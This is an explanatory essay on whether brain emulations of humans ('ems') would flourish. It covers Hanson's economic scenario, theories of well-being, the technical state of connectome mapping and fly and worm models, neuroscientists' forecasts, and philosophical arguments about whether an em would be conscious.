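# Will Emulated Minds Flourish? The Lives and Prospects of Digital Copies of Humans

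## What is an em, and what would it mean for one to flourish?

An em, short for brain emulation, is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think and behave as that person would. Nobody has built one. The idea interests economists as well as neuroscientists because an employer could make as many copies as it wanted of an em that could do a lawyer's or an engineer's job. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) forecasts that ems could become cheap within about a century, displace humans in most jobs, and spend most of their time working for wages near the cost of their own hardware. He also expects that most of them would think it good to be an em. Whether they would be right depends partly on what an em is and partly on what makes any life go well, which philosophers have long disputed.

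### A model of one brain

The usual technical description comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap that Sandberg and Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute wrote after a 2007 workshop. They propose scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that, on suitable hardware, it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Unlike a simulation, which in their terms only has to match a system's outward results, an emulation has to reach those results by the same internal steps.

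Sandberg and Bostrom also define the difference between simulation and emulation formally. A system's state x changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) for an input I, and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own rule F, simulates the first if the same inputs and nearly the same starting state give the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A model of a brain would probably fail this strict test, because brain activity is likely to be chaotic, so tiny differences in the starting state would grow until the model and the brain diverged. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, in which the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise. An em might then sometimes make a different choice from the original, but only one the original could as easily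 have made.

A chatbot that imitates someone is a simulation in this sense. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may reproduce the diarist's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up, whereas an em would either remember the event or report that it could not. A diary contains too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. This also matters for judging welfare. Cheerful sentences from the diary model are evidence about how the diarist wrote, whereas an em's statement that it is happy would come from the same processes that produced such statements in the original person. If ems feel anything, that statement deserves about as much trust as the original person's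 would.

An em also differs from an AI built from scratch. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, an interview by the science journalist John Horgan, Hanson compares the brain to an old program to be run on a new computer. One could watch the program, guess how it works and write a replacement, which is roughly what AI researchers do. Or one could write an emulator that makes the new computer behave like the old one, and run the program without understanding it. The comparison is somewhat dated, because today's leading AI systems learn from data and nobody writes out their goals line by line, but their origins still differ from an em's. An em gets its desires from what Hanson calls the "spaghetti code" of human evolution and keeps them even where they no longer serve a purpose, so it would have a person's loneliness and pride as well as their job skills.

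Building an em would take three technologies: cheap, fast computers; brain scans with enough spatial and chemical detail; and models of how each type of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. People disagree about whether all three can arrive within a century. Hanson thinks the order in which they arrive matters. If computers come last, people will see ems coming and many can take part in the transition. If the cell models come last, ems could appear with little warning and be controlled by only a few people. He expects the earliest scans to take the brain apart, so the original person would not survive.

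Emulation could also succeed to different degrees. Sandberg and Bostrom put three kinds of emulation at the top of their scale: one that can fill a human social role such as a job, one that has conscious experiences, and one that counts as the same person as the original. They leave all three aside as too hard to define or measure. An employer needs only an em that can do the job, but an em presumably has to feel something to have a good or bad life.

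### Copies, speeds and bodies

An em's life would differ from the life of the person it emulates in three ways. Anyone with blank hardware and access to the em could copy it. The copy would start with exactly the same memories and habits as the original em, and the two would diverge as their experiences differed. The copy would also be a trained adult from the start, so no one would have to pay for its childhood.

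An em can also run at different speeds. Hanson estimates that the cost of running one rises roughly in proportion to its speed, over a range of at least a million times faster or slower than a human. His typical em is a kilo-em, which runs at 1,000 times human speed. A kilo-em experiences a year in under nine hours of clock time, and a twelve-hour working day in 43 seconds.

Finally, an em needs no biological body. It can live and work in virtual reality or control a machine, and a kilo-em that wanted a physical body to match its speed would need one about a millimetre tall. Hunger and sickness become optional, but an em still needs some kind of body. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) warns that an emulation with no connection to the world would probably go mad or attempt suicide, but that even crude fingers and eyes might be enough for it to find life worth living and to earn a wage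 by writing novels or doing mathematics.

### From Moravec to *The Age of Em*

The idea predates Hanson's work. Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, imagined a robot surgeon operating on a patient who stays awake. The surgeon studies a clump of about 100 neurons, writes a program that behaves the same way, and wires it in alongside the clump. The patient holds a button that switches between the neurons and the program, and presses it until satisfied that there is no difference. The surgeon then removes the clump and moves to the next one, until the whole mind is running on the computer beside the table. The patient can then turn up a control marked "speed" and think a thousand times faster.

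Moravec, a roboticist then at Stanford, also foresaw copies, backups and travel by radio. He was concerned with how humans could keep up with machines that would otherwise outclass them. He expected people to gradually lose their individuality in the process, as minds traded memories and skills and eventually merged, but this does not seem to have troubled him much.

Hanson's 1994 essay asked how the same technology would affect population and wages once people could copy workers. He argued that the number of "uploads", his word at the time, could grow as fast as factories could build hardware for them. Wages would then fall, and the population would fill with the descendants of those few who valued life even when it was hard. *The Age of Em* expanded the essay to describe a whole society, including its cities, law, religion and love affairs. A revised paperback in 2018 added four sections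 and made the text 18% longer.

In the book, Hanson assumes that ems are cheap and then applies standard theory from many fields, especially economics. He assumes that brains remain too poorly understood to redesign ems beyond a limited set of mind tweaks, small changes comparable to a precisely targeted drug. He usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation. When he needs a number, he takes the most likely value or the one that keeps the analysis simple. He defended the resulting scenario to Horgan, saying that it is one of many and may not happen, but deserves a book if its chance is at least one percent.

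His predictions are therefore conditional, and a critic can accept his assumptions about the technology while rejecting the lightly regulated markets. Hanson also supposed that other forms of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived, leaving a long period of strong demand for em labour. That now looks doubtful, because AI systems not based on brain scans often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, while Zanichelli and colleagues found that emulation of mouse and human brains was still at the proof-of-concept stage. This makes an economy run on em labour less likely, but it leaves open how well ems would live if they existed.

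### Four accounts of a good life

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean what is good for a person in itself, rather than as a means to something else. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) gives wealth as its example of something good only as a means. So poverty can make an em's life worse only through what it prevents or forces on the em.

Philosophers usually divide theories of well-being as Derek Parfit (1984) did in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, into those based on happiness, those based on the fulfilment of desires, and those that list things good for us whether or not we want them. Another account, perfectionism, grounds the good in human nature. Many philosophers treat it as one explanation of why certain things belong on the list, but it raises separate problems for a being that engineers can alter.

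Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure chiefly by its intensity and duration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes a well-known objection. If Bentham is right, a barely sentient oyster with faint pleasures would have a better life than a human with eighty good years, provided the oyster lived long enough. John Stuart Mill replied in effect that pleasures also differ in quality, and that people who have experienced both kinds should judge which is better.

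Robert Nozick's objection, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), comes closer to the em's situation. He imagined a machine that could give its user any experience, such as writing a great novel, and thought it would be a mistake to plug in because we want to do things, not just experience doing them. An em in a virtual office is in a different position, because its colleagues and the contract it drafts are real. Nozick's worry applies better to the occasional simulations that ems in Hanson's world agree to enter and cannot, at the time, tell from reality.

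Desire theorists answer Nozick by saying that a life goes well when the person actually gets what she wants. But they must also say which desires count. Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, with a free supply always available. If well-being were the sum of satisfied desires, addiction to this drug would be a benefit. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), and others instead counted what people would want if they were fully informed.

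Objective list theorists specify which things are good for a person. Their lists commonly include knowledge and friendship, and some add autonomy. Critics find it high-handed to tell people that something is good for them when they neither want nor enjoy it. A hybrid view partly answers this objection by counting the listed goods only when the person enjoys or wants them.

Perfectionism goes back to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, which argues that a thing's good lies in performing its characteristic activity well, and that for humans this activity is the exercise of reason. Thomas Hurka's *Perfectionism* (1993) is a modern version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Aristotle's argument seems to confuse being a good specimen of humanity with having a life that is good for oneself.

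### Worth living, and living well

All four accounts allow for degrees, and two levels matter here. A life worth living contains more good than bad for the one who lives it. A life below that level, such as one of permanent agony, is worse for the person than no life at all. Flourishing is a much higher level, at which someone lives well. Some philosophers avoid the word because it suggests a natural purpose, as in a flourishing plant, but a hedonist can use it for a life rich in pleasure.

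The gap between the two levels matters because Hanson's argument is mostly about the lower one. In his 1994 essay, he imagines an uploaded contract lawyer deciding whether to let someone copy her. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life "worth living", meaning better than never having existed. If a few lawyers reason this way and nobody stops them, they keep agreeing to copies until pay falls to the least that any of them will accept. This process doesn't require the copies to flourish, although they might if ems work better when they are thriving.

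Suppose one of these copies works twelve subjective hours a day, which is about what Hanson expects of ems. It enjoys the work, owns almost nothing and wants nothing else.

A hedonist like Bentham should rate this life highly, because the em enjoys itself for twelve hours a day and few humans do. The em's speed doesn't reduce the value of that enjoyment, provided duration means subjective duration. Mill would ask whether someone who had experienced other pleasures would choose drafting contracts over them. The em is fairly well placed to answer, since it remembers other pleasures from a human life.

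Desire theorists would disagree about this em. All its desires are met, and it has the kind of life it prefers, but a theorist who adds up fulfilled desires may reach only a modest total because the em has so few. A theorist who considers informed desires can compare the em with two standard cases. In the first, an orphan brought up in a monastery chooses to stay a monk because he has no idea what a cook's or a gardener's life is like, so we can learn little from his choice about what would be best for him. The em is different because it remembers evenings off. It is closer to the second case, John Rawls's example of a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that counting grass is then the best life for her, so long as she is not suffering from some neurosis. For an em, we would similarly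 need to ask how it came to want nothing else. This lawyer's love of her work is real if employers picked her out of thousands because of it, but her contentment is harder to trust if a mind tweak removed her other wishes.

A list theorist would ask what the em does during the twelve hours and the rest of the day, including whether its colleagues are friends, whether it learns anything, and whether it could stop working. Poverty matters again here because of its effects, since an em that cannot pay for its own hardware may be unable to refuse work. A perfectionist would grant that legal work exercises reason, perhaps to a very high standard, but would still worry about the em's unused capacities. That worry has limits, since many admired human lives are just as narrow. It is also somewhat unclear whose nature sets the standard. Human nature seems the right measure for an unaltered em, but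 it may not be for one that has been altered enough.

Lacking property is not bad in itself on any of these accounts, and this life is worth living on nearly all of them, provided the em is conscious. The philosopher David Benatar, who holds that existence is always a net harm, would disagree, but he would say the same of every human life. The accounts differ on whether the em flourishes, and they differ most if someone changes what it wants. If a tweak deleted the em's wish for friends and left it slightly happier at its desk, a hedonist would have to count that as an improvement, and a theorist who looks only at the em's present desires would find nothing missing. A list theorist who includes friendship would say the em had lost something valuable, even though asking the em would not reveal the loss.

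## Could human brains be emulated within a century?

How well ems would live matters in practice only if someone can build one, and nobody is close to emulating a human brain. Neuroscientists have fully mapped the wiring of a worm's nervous system and a fruit fly's, but less than a millionth of a human brain's, and no model yet reproduces all of any animal's behavior. But a century is a long time, and the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen more than a hundredfold since the 1980s. The biggest technical doubt is whether researchers can work out how a brain behaves from dead tissue, since they will probably never be able to record every neuron in a living human. There is also an economic doubt, because employers may have no use for ems by the time the technology is ready.

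### From a living brain to a running model

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the project starts while the animal is alive, because a dead brain gives little information about how strongly its neurons respond to one another. To watch many neurons at once, researchers usually use calcium imaging, which requires altering an animal's genes so that its neurons glow when active. This method can follow up to a million neurons, but at that scale it takes only about two pictures a second, and many neurons fire much faster than that. Electrodes record every electrical pulse, or spike, but reach at most a few thousand cells.

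Researchers then scan the brain destructively. They fix it with chemicals to hold its structure in place, remove it, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and image each slice with an electron microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide, so each pixel should cover no more than 10 to 20 nanometres. Software aligns the images and traces each fibre through them. If the slices are 20 nanometres thick, a fibre one millimetre long crosses 50,000 images, and a single mistake can cut off everything beyond that point or join it to the wrong cell. People therefore have to proofread the result, and until recently their labour made up more than 95% of the cost of mapping mammalian tissue.

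The finished connectome leaves out most of the brain's chemistry. Electron microscopy shows where two neurons meet, but it shows little about which receptors are at the synapse or which ion channels are in the cell. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue in a gel until an ordinary light microscope can resolve synapses, and it keeps molecular labels that electron microscopy loses. Nobody has tried it on anything near the scale of a human brain.

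Modellers then need an equation for each neuron. A common simple choice is the leaky integrate-and-fire model, which treats the cell as a leaking capacitor. Its voltage V follows

τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + R·I

where I is the incoming current, R is the resistance of the cell's membrane, V₀ is the resting voltage, and τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to rest. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V resets. Simulating one such neuron takes as few as 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per millisecond. A more realistic model that tracks the ion channels takes hundreds, or more than a thousand. Nobody knows how much of this detail an em would need.

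The values in these equations have to come from recordings, but passive recordings rarely determine them, because quite different values can produce the same activity. A model with the wrong values may therefore match the data, in which case it is only a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense. Researchers learn more by interfering with the brain, such as by switching on one neuron with light and watching which others respond.

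Researchers validate a finished model by comparing it with recordings they held back, repeating on the model the interventions they made on the animal, and giving it a body to see if it behaves like the animal. None of these tests would show whether the model feels anything.

### From worm to human

In 2025, five well-studied animals stood at very different points along this path. The table draws on figures from Zanichelli and colleagues.

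| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Most neurons recorded at once | An advanced model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete, for about ten individuals | About 150 | 136 neurons and a simulated body that crawls in a zigzag |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete, for a female brain and a male brain and nerve cord | Tens of thousands | Whole brain, with feeding and grooming circuits |
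| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, proofreading unfinished | About 80,000 | Single circuits, such as one for eye position |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 1 mm³ of cortex, 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million | A patch of visual cortex with 52,000 detailed neurons |
| Human | About 86 billion | 1 mm³ of cortex, 0.00007% of the brain | About 100 | 86 billion simple neurons, with wiring estimated from MRI |

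A wiring map alone may not be enough to emulate a brain. John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues published the worm's connectome in 1986, after some 15 years of tracing fibres by hand, but forty years later there is still no faithful emulation. Part of the reason is that the worm's neurons also communicate outside their synapses, using more than 300 signalling molecules called neuropeptides. Randi and colleagues (2023) switched on neurons one at a time, measured 23,433 pairs, and found that signals often travelled differently from what they would have predicted from the anatomy.

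Data are also scarce. Simeon and colleagues (2024) pooled recordings from 284 worms to train networks that predict the animal's neural activity, and the predictions stayed accurate for about 20 seconds. If the trend they found continues, accurate predictions for about two minutes would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

However, this delay is partly due to neglect. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and no large organisation has tried to emulate the worm as a single engineering project. This makes forty years without a worm em weaker evidence that emulation is difficult.

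Mapping has gone much better. The cost per neuron fell from about $16,500 for the original worm connectome to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. At that rate, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Another fall by the same factor would reduce that to about $50 billion, which is a lot for one brain but not for a technology that could replace the world's workforce. This calculation is optimistic because mammalian neurons are bigger and more tangled than a fish's. Proofreading the local branches of one mouse cortical neuron takes a person about 40 hours, and estimates for mapping a whole mouse brain start at $1 billion.

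Imaging a human brain within a decade at current speeds would also take about 30,000 electron microscopes. The raw images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, compared with about 16 zettabytes of digital storage worldwide in 2025. Compression can already shrink such images 128-fold without spoiling the reconstruction. That would leave about 20 exabytes, a few times what a very large data centre holds. These are huge engineering problems, but money and better machines could solve them.

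Zanichelli and colleagues expect a complete recording of a human brain's activity at the level of single neurons to remain permanently out of reach. Light scatters in brain tissue, so cellular imaging reaches only the top millimetre or so of a mouse's brain. It also depends on genetic engineering that is ruled out in humans. Surgeons have recorded about 100 human neurons at once with a single probe, typically for 10 to 20 minutes during an operation.

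One proposal is to start with small animals in which researchers can both record nearly all the neurons and map the wiring, and learn from them how to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules. Researchers would then apply the same rules to a human scan. A good test is under way in zebrafish, where one team recorded more than 70,000 neurons in a single larva for two hours and is now mapping the same animal's brain. Mice would come next, and would be the first animals in which researchers had to use the rules in place of most recordings. If the rules fail in mice, a perfect human connectome would not be enough to make an em.

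Computing power is a smaller obstacle, though headlines about it can mislead. Lu and colleagues ran a model with 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. They had no human wiring diagram, so they estimated how likely cubes of tissue three millimetres across were to be connected. The model has as many neurons as a human brain but does not copy any particular person's. Hanson's typical kilo-em would also have to run at least 65,000 times faster than this model, presumably with more detailed neurons.

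### A fly's brain in a simulated body

Early in 2026 a startup, Eon Systems, showed a video of a virtual fly that follows taste cues towards slices of banana, stops to clean itself when dust builds up, then walks on and begins to eat. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim that it had connected a complete brain emulation to a virtual body. Eon Systems' own *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) more modestly describes the work as an integration of brain and body models that other groups had mostly published already, and gives a long list of what is missing.

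Two things in it come directly from real flies: the wiring and the shape of the body. Researchers traced the wiring, about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections, from electron microscope images of an adult female's brain. The body, which has 87 independent joints, takes its shape from an X-ray scan.

Much of the rest is assumption. Philip Shiu and colleagues, who published the brain model in 2024, used the leaky integrate-and-fire equation for every neuron. They used predictions of which chemical each neuron releases to decide whether it excites or inhibits its neighbours. The strength of each connection is its number of synapses multiplied by the same constant throughout the brain. They chose this constant so that activating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second would make a particular feeding neuron fire at about 80% of its maximum. The model's neurons are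 silent until stimulated, unlike in a living brain.

The model predicts surprisingly well for something so crude. Shiu and colleagues compared it with experiments in which they recorded, silenced or activated neurons in real flies, mostly in the circuits for feeding and for cleaning the antennae. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it was right in 91% of 164 cases. The co-founder's announcement, reposted in Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload*, gives 95%. Shiu is a co-author of the 2025 report and a member of Eon's team, so neither figure comes from an outside evaluator. Still, the result suggests that the wiring determines much of what these circuits do.

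Eon then connected the brain model to the body in a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds. When a virtual leg touches sugar, the program activates the matching taste neurons. It then computes the brain's response, reads the activity of a few neurons that normally carry commands to the body, and moves the body accordingly. The movement changes what the fly senses next.

The video overstates the brain's role in this loop. A fly has over 1,000 of these command neurons, and Eon uses only a handful, for actions such as turning, moving forward and grooming. The engineers chose by hand how strongly each one should affect the body. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, produce the leg movements. Eon compares this to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel and pedals without modelling the engine. The fly's visual system is also running, but the company admits it is somewhat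 "decorative" because it barely affects what the fly does. So the walking is a simulation, even if the brain model is arguably a crude emulation.

The virtual fly also cannot learn. In a real brain, experience strengthens some synapses, weakens others and creates new ones. A male fly that a female has rejected, for example, remembers the experience and changes his behaviour. In Eon's model, the strength of every connection stays fixed. Only the neurons' voltages change, and they soon return to their resting level. Once the activity from a stimulus dies away, the brain is exactly as it was before, so the virtual fly would respond to its thousandth speck of dust exactly as it did to the first.

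An em with its synapses frozen at the moment of the scan might remember its childhood and its legal training, but like a person with severe amnesia, it could not remember a new client or make a new friend. A connectome cannot supply the rules by which synapses change, because it records the brain at a single moment. Researchers would have to discover those rules in living animals, and they cannot yet reliably track how a brain's wiring changes over time.

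A newer map may help researchers emulate how a fly controls its body. The female brain map stops at the neck, so it leaves out the nerve cord, the fly's rough equivalent of our spinal cord. Berg and colleagues have now mapped the entire central nervous system of a male, which has about 166,000 neurons, including about 33,000 in the nerve cord. Researchers can use this map to follow a command from the brain to the circuits that move the legs in a single animal. Eon mentions adding the nerve cord as a useful next step. This might let the fly's own wiring take over some of the work of the trained controllers, but it wouldn't help with the learning problem.

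### What neuroscientists expect

The plan to work from a preserved brain assumes that the brain's structure holds the person's memories. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024 about whether they believe this. Thirty-three specialized in how the brain stores memories, and the other 279 had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference.

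About 70% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the pattern and strength of connections between neurons, rather than finer molecular details. Fewer, 46%, thought that a complete static snapshot of a brain, down to its biomolecules, would in principle be enough to recover at least one specific memory, while 32% thought it would not.

The survey also asked whether an animal brain preserved under ideal conditions could in theory yield an emulation with the original animal's memories. The median respondent gave this a 40% chance if researchers had only general knowledge of how the species' neurons behave, and 62% if they had also recorded that animal's brain cells before it died. The difference matters for ems because complete recordings of a human brain are very unlikely. According to *How likely is brain preservation to work*, doubters mainly objected that a brain's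 structure is not enough without measurements of its activity.

On the easier question of whether a preserved brain would keep enough information to decode at least some memories, answers clustered around 75% and 10%, so an average hides the disagreement. Memory specialists were somewhat more pessimistic, with a median of 30% against 50% for the rest, but there were too few of them to rule out chance.

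The respondents also gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated at least one member of each species. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues set a strict standard, counting only an emulation whose behaviour is indistinguishable from the original's. The median answers were:

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
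| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The estimated date for human brain emulation is rougher than it looks. Respondents had to choose from a fixed list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150, so nobody could answer 2110. Only 12% of the specialists and 7% of the conference group replied, and people interested in emulation may have been more willing to finish a survey that asked about it. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which should have limited this bias. But knowing about memory doesn't necessarily make someone a good forecaster, and some respondents described their own answers as wild speculation.

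Even so, the median is close to Hanson's "roughly a century". He was fairly cautious about the rest of his forecast. He expected his analysis to be usefully informative in at least 30% of futures where his main assumptions held, and in at least 10% of all futures.

### Will AI come first?

Hanson based his assumption that other AI would still be less than halfway to human ability partly on an informal survey. He asked experienced researchers how far their own branch of AI had moved towards human-level ability over the previous twenty years. They typically said 5% to 10%, and most had not noticed any acceleration. At that rate, AI would take two to four centuries to reach human level, and would get between a quarter and half of the way there in the century he allowed for ems.

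The blogger Scott Alexander, who reviewed *The Age of Em* in 2016, objected that larger and more formal surveys had asked AI researchers directly for dates, and their answers pointed to around the middle of this century. His objection looks right. Hanson's method extends a vague impression of past progress in a straight line, so it could not have detected a sudden change in the rate. By 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues had listed chess, Go, reading comprehension, software development and parts of mathematics among the tasks where AI had approached, matched or passed human performance. No one can measure exactly what share of human ability this amounts to, but "less than halfway" is hard to defend for desk work now that AI can handle day-long software tasks, and Hanson expected ems to do mostly desk work.

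However, AI might bring ems sooner. It has already greatly sped up the slowest step in mapping. In 2018, tracing a fly neuron by hand took about 11 hours. With automated tracing and better tools, the team that finished the female fly's brain needed about 19 minutes of proofreading per neuron. A newer system, PATHFINDER, increased proofreading speed 84-fold on high-quality images of mouse brain. AI could also help with the harder problem of predicting a neuron's behavior from its structure, since this means finding patterns in very large datasets, which AI does well.

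Other steps will be harder to speed up. Someone still has to build thousands of microscopes and make the recordings before AI can find patterns in them. Experiments on learning take as long as the animal takes to learn. But AI could design better sensors and run many experiments in parallel, and a few decades of such help might achieve more than a century of work by a few hundred specialists. The neuroscientists who chose 2125 answered in 2024, before much of the recent progress, and a similar survey today might well produce earlier dates.

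The same progress in AI weakens the economic case for ems, on which Hanson's scenario depends. An AI that could solve the remaining problems of neuroscience could probably also draft contracts and manage projects, and nobody would need to scan a brain to get it. Hanson expected a long period of demand for em labour, but if AI is what makes ems possible, that period may be very short or may never happen. If ems arrive anyway, cheap AI would also lower their wages.

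Zanichelli and colleagues mention other reasons to build ems: basic science, testing treatments for brain disorders, and the hope that AI with a human-like design would be easier to align with human values. Some people would also want to be scanned to go on living. A rich society with advanced AI might easily afford this, even without money from employers. The first ems might then be research subjects or dying volunteers rather than workers.

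A human em by the early 22nd century seems quite possible, and AI makes it somewhat more likely, provided that researchers work out how to infer a neuron's behaviour and learning rules from a preserved brain. An economy that depends on the labour of billions of ems seems much less likely than it did in 2016. For that to happen, either AI progress would have to stall well short of human ability while neuroscience kept advancing, or employers would have to still want human minds for some large class of work.

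## Would an em be conscious?

On most accounts of well-being, nothing can go well or badly for a being that feels nothing. Bentham measured well-being by pleasure and pain, and an unconscious em would have neither. An objective list theorist, who counts things like knowledge as good in themselves, could grant that an unconscious em knows a great deal of contract law, but it is hard to see how the em would be better off for it. Desire theories leave the most room for an unconscious em to have well-being, since it would still pursue goals that other people could frustrate. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), cites a suggestion by Robert Long and colleagues that frustrating an AI's preferences might be wrong even if it is unconscious. Still, few people would say that such an em was flourishing.

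Here, a being is "conscious" if there is something it is like to be that being, which is the meaning the philosopher Thomas Nagel gave the word in 1974. A bat is presumably conscious in this sense, and a stone is not. An em would talk and work like a person, but that doesn't settle whether there would be anything it is like to be an em, and philosophers disagree about this.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

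The best-known argument that ems would be conscious resembles Moravec's story of the robot surgeon. Chalmers (1995) uses it in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* to defend the principle that two systems with the same functional organisation have the same experiences. A description of a system's functional organisation lists its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the other parts and on outside inputs, but not what the parts are made of. It has to be detailed enough to determine everything the system can do, and Chalmers thinks this probably requires describing a brain down to single neurons. An em that met Sandberg and Bostrom's strict definition at that level would share its original's functional organisation.

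Chalmers assumes that the principle is false and tries to show that this leads somewhere absurd:

1. Suppose a silicon robot could have the same functional organisation as a conscious person and yet feel nothing.
2. Then there could be a series of cases between the person and the robot. In each, a chip that does exactly the same job replaces one more neuron, so behaviour never changes.
3. Somewhere along the series consciousness disappears, either suddenly or by fading.
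4. It would be very strange for it to disappear suddenly, because then swapping a single neuron could switch off a whole field of vivid experience. No other known law of nature has a jump like that.
5. It would also be very strange for it to fade, because the person halfway along would be wrong about almost everything he was experiencing.
6. So the robot is probably conscious after all.

Most of the dispute is about whether experience would fade as silicon replaced parts of the brain. Chalmers imagines Joe, whose brain is half silicon, at a basketball game. If Joe's experience has faded, he sees tepid pink where he used to see bright red, and hears the crowd as a distant rumble. But he still praises the bright uniforms and complains about the noise, because his brain works just as it did before. He is sane, attentive and conscious, and has no way of discovering his mistake. Some blind patients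 make a similar mistake when they insist that they can see, but Chalmers answers that, unlike Joe, they have damaged reasoning.

In the philosopher John Searle's version of the halfway stage, the patient realises that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers objects that this horrified thought has nowhere to occur. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did when the patient was enjoying the game, and Searle presumably doesn't think the thought occurs in the chips.

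Even if the robot feels something, it might not feel what the person feels. Chalmers therefore adds a second argument, about a robot that sees blue where the person sees red. Somewhere in the series there must be two cases that differ in at most a tenth of the brain but have noticeably different experiences. A surgeon could install the silicon version of that tenth as a backup, with a switch. Flipping the switch back and forth would make an apple look red, then blue, then red again to someone staring at it, but that person would notice no change. Seth replies that people often fail to notice changes in their experience, and van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima, in *Let's Dance!*, accuse Chalmers of equivocating. Chalmers now considers the fading argument stronger.

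The series ends with a brain made of chips, whereas an em would be a program on a computer whose processors each update many simulated neurons in turn. Chalmers extends the argument to cover this case. He imagines replacing each neuron with a tiny clerk, then letting the clerks combine their tasks and keep records on paper, until one clerk does all the work. If the pattern of cause and effect survives among the marks on paper, he thinks the experience does too. Many people find this incredible, but Chalmers answers that 100 billion cells in a skull are conscious, which is just as incredible.

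### Could experience fade without anyone noticing?

Ned Block objects that Chalmers assumes what he needs to prove. Chalmers calls Joe's mind healthy because it works like a healthy person's, but someone who thinks neurons matter for consciousness could say that Joe's ability to observe his own experience has broken down. *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025) discusses this objection and adds one that doesn't require Joe to be wrong about a faded experience.

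Suppose that an experience is a pattern of activity across the whole brain, and that only activity in a brain counts. Replacing Joe's neurons preserves the pattern, but makes it less and less clear that he still has a brain. Mogensen compares this to gradually replacing the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold. At some point it is unclear whether the statue is still a bronze, but it never becomes a bronze of someone else. Similarly, it may become unclear whether Joe is having his original vivid experience, but he never has a pale one instead. So he is never clearly conscious and badly mistaken about his experience.

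Mogensen suggests another comparison for readers who think there must be an exact point where consciousness ends. Suppose someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" again and again, pressing more lightly each time. The writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay bright yellow until there is no longer a sentence on the page. Joe's experience might likewise stay vivid until the brain activity that carries it gives out.

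These replies face problems. The statue comparison works only if consciousness can have borderline cases, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, find hard to accept. Mogensen answers that evolution led from single cells to humans by small steps, so a sharp line between conscious and unconscious beings would be odd too. A harder case is one in which the surgeon replaces all of Joe's neurons for vision first. It seems that Joe would then be blind without knowing it, which is the sort of error Chalmers finds absurd. To avoid this, Mogensen has to say that the parts of an experience exist only as parts of the whole, so Joe can't lose his sight and keep his hearing in this way.

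Seth rejects an earlier step, the claim that a chip could do exactly the same job as a neuron. Some neurons seem to fire to protect themselves from the waste products of their metabolism, so a perfect substitute would need a metabolism too. Others respond to nitric oxide, a gas that drifts through cell membranes, and a chip would have to detect it in an impractically large number of places. Chalmers anticipated this kind of objection. His principle applies to silicon only if silicon can copy the organisation of a brain.

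For ems, the objection is mostly a doubt about feasibility. A program can treat waste products and nitric oxide as more variables to track. If engineers leave them out and the em behaves differently from its original, they have built a bad em. If it behaves the same, the omission may not have mattered. But Seth is right that we learn less from imagining a replacement if nobody could ever carry it out.

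Mogensen's replies seem to show that someone who already believes consciousness is biological can keep believing it without contradiction, but they don't give anyone else a reason to believe it. So the replacement argument still supports the view that ems would be conscious, though it falls well short of proof.

### Rain in a computer

Searle also objected more directly that a computer modelling a process does not thereby produce it. In 1980 he pointed out that water pipes could in principle have the same organisation as a brain, and denied that the pipes would be conscious. In his view, consciousness is a higher-level feature of the brain's biology. Seth similarly argues in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet. If they are right, an em on an ordinary digital computer would feel nothing, even though it would be an excellent model of a conscious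 person.

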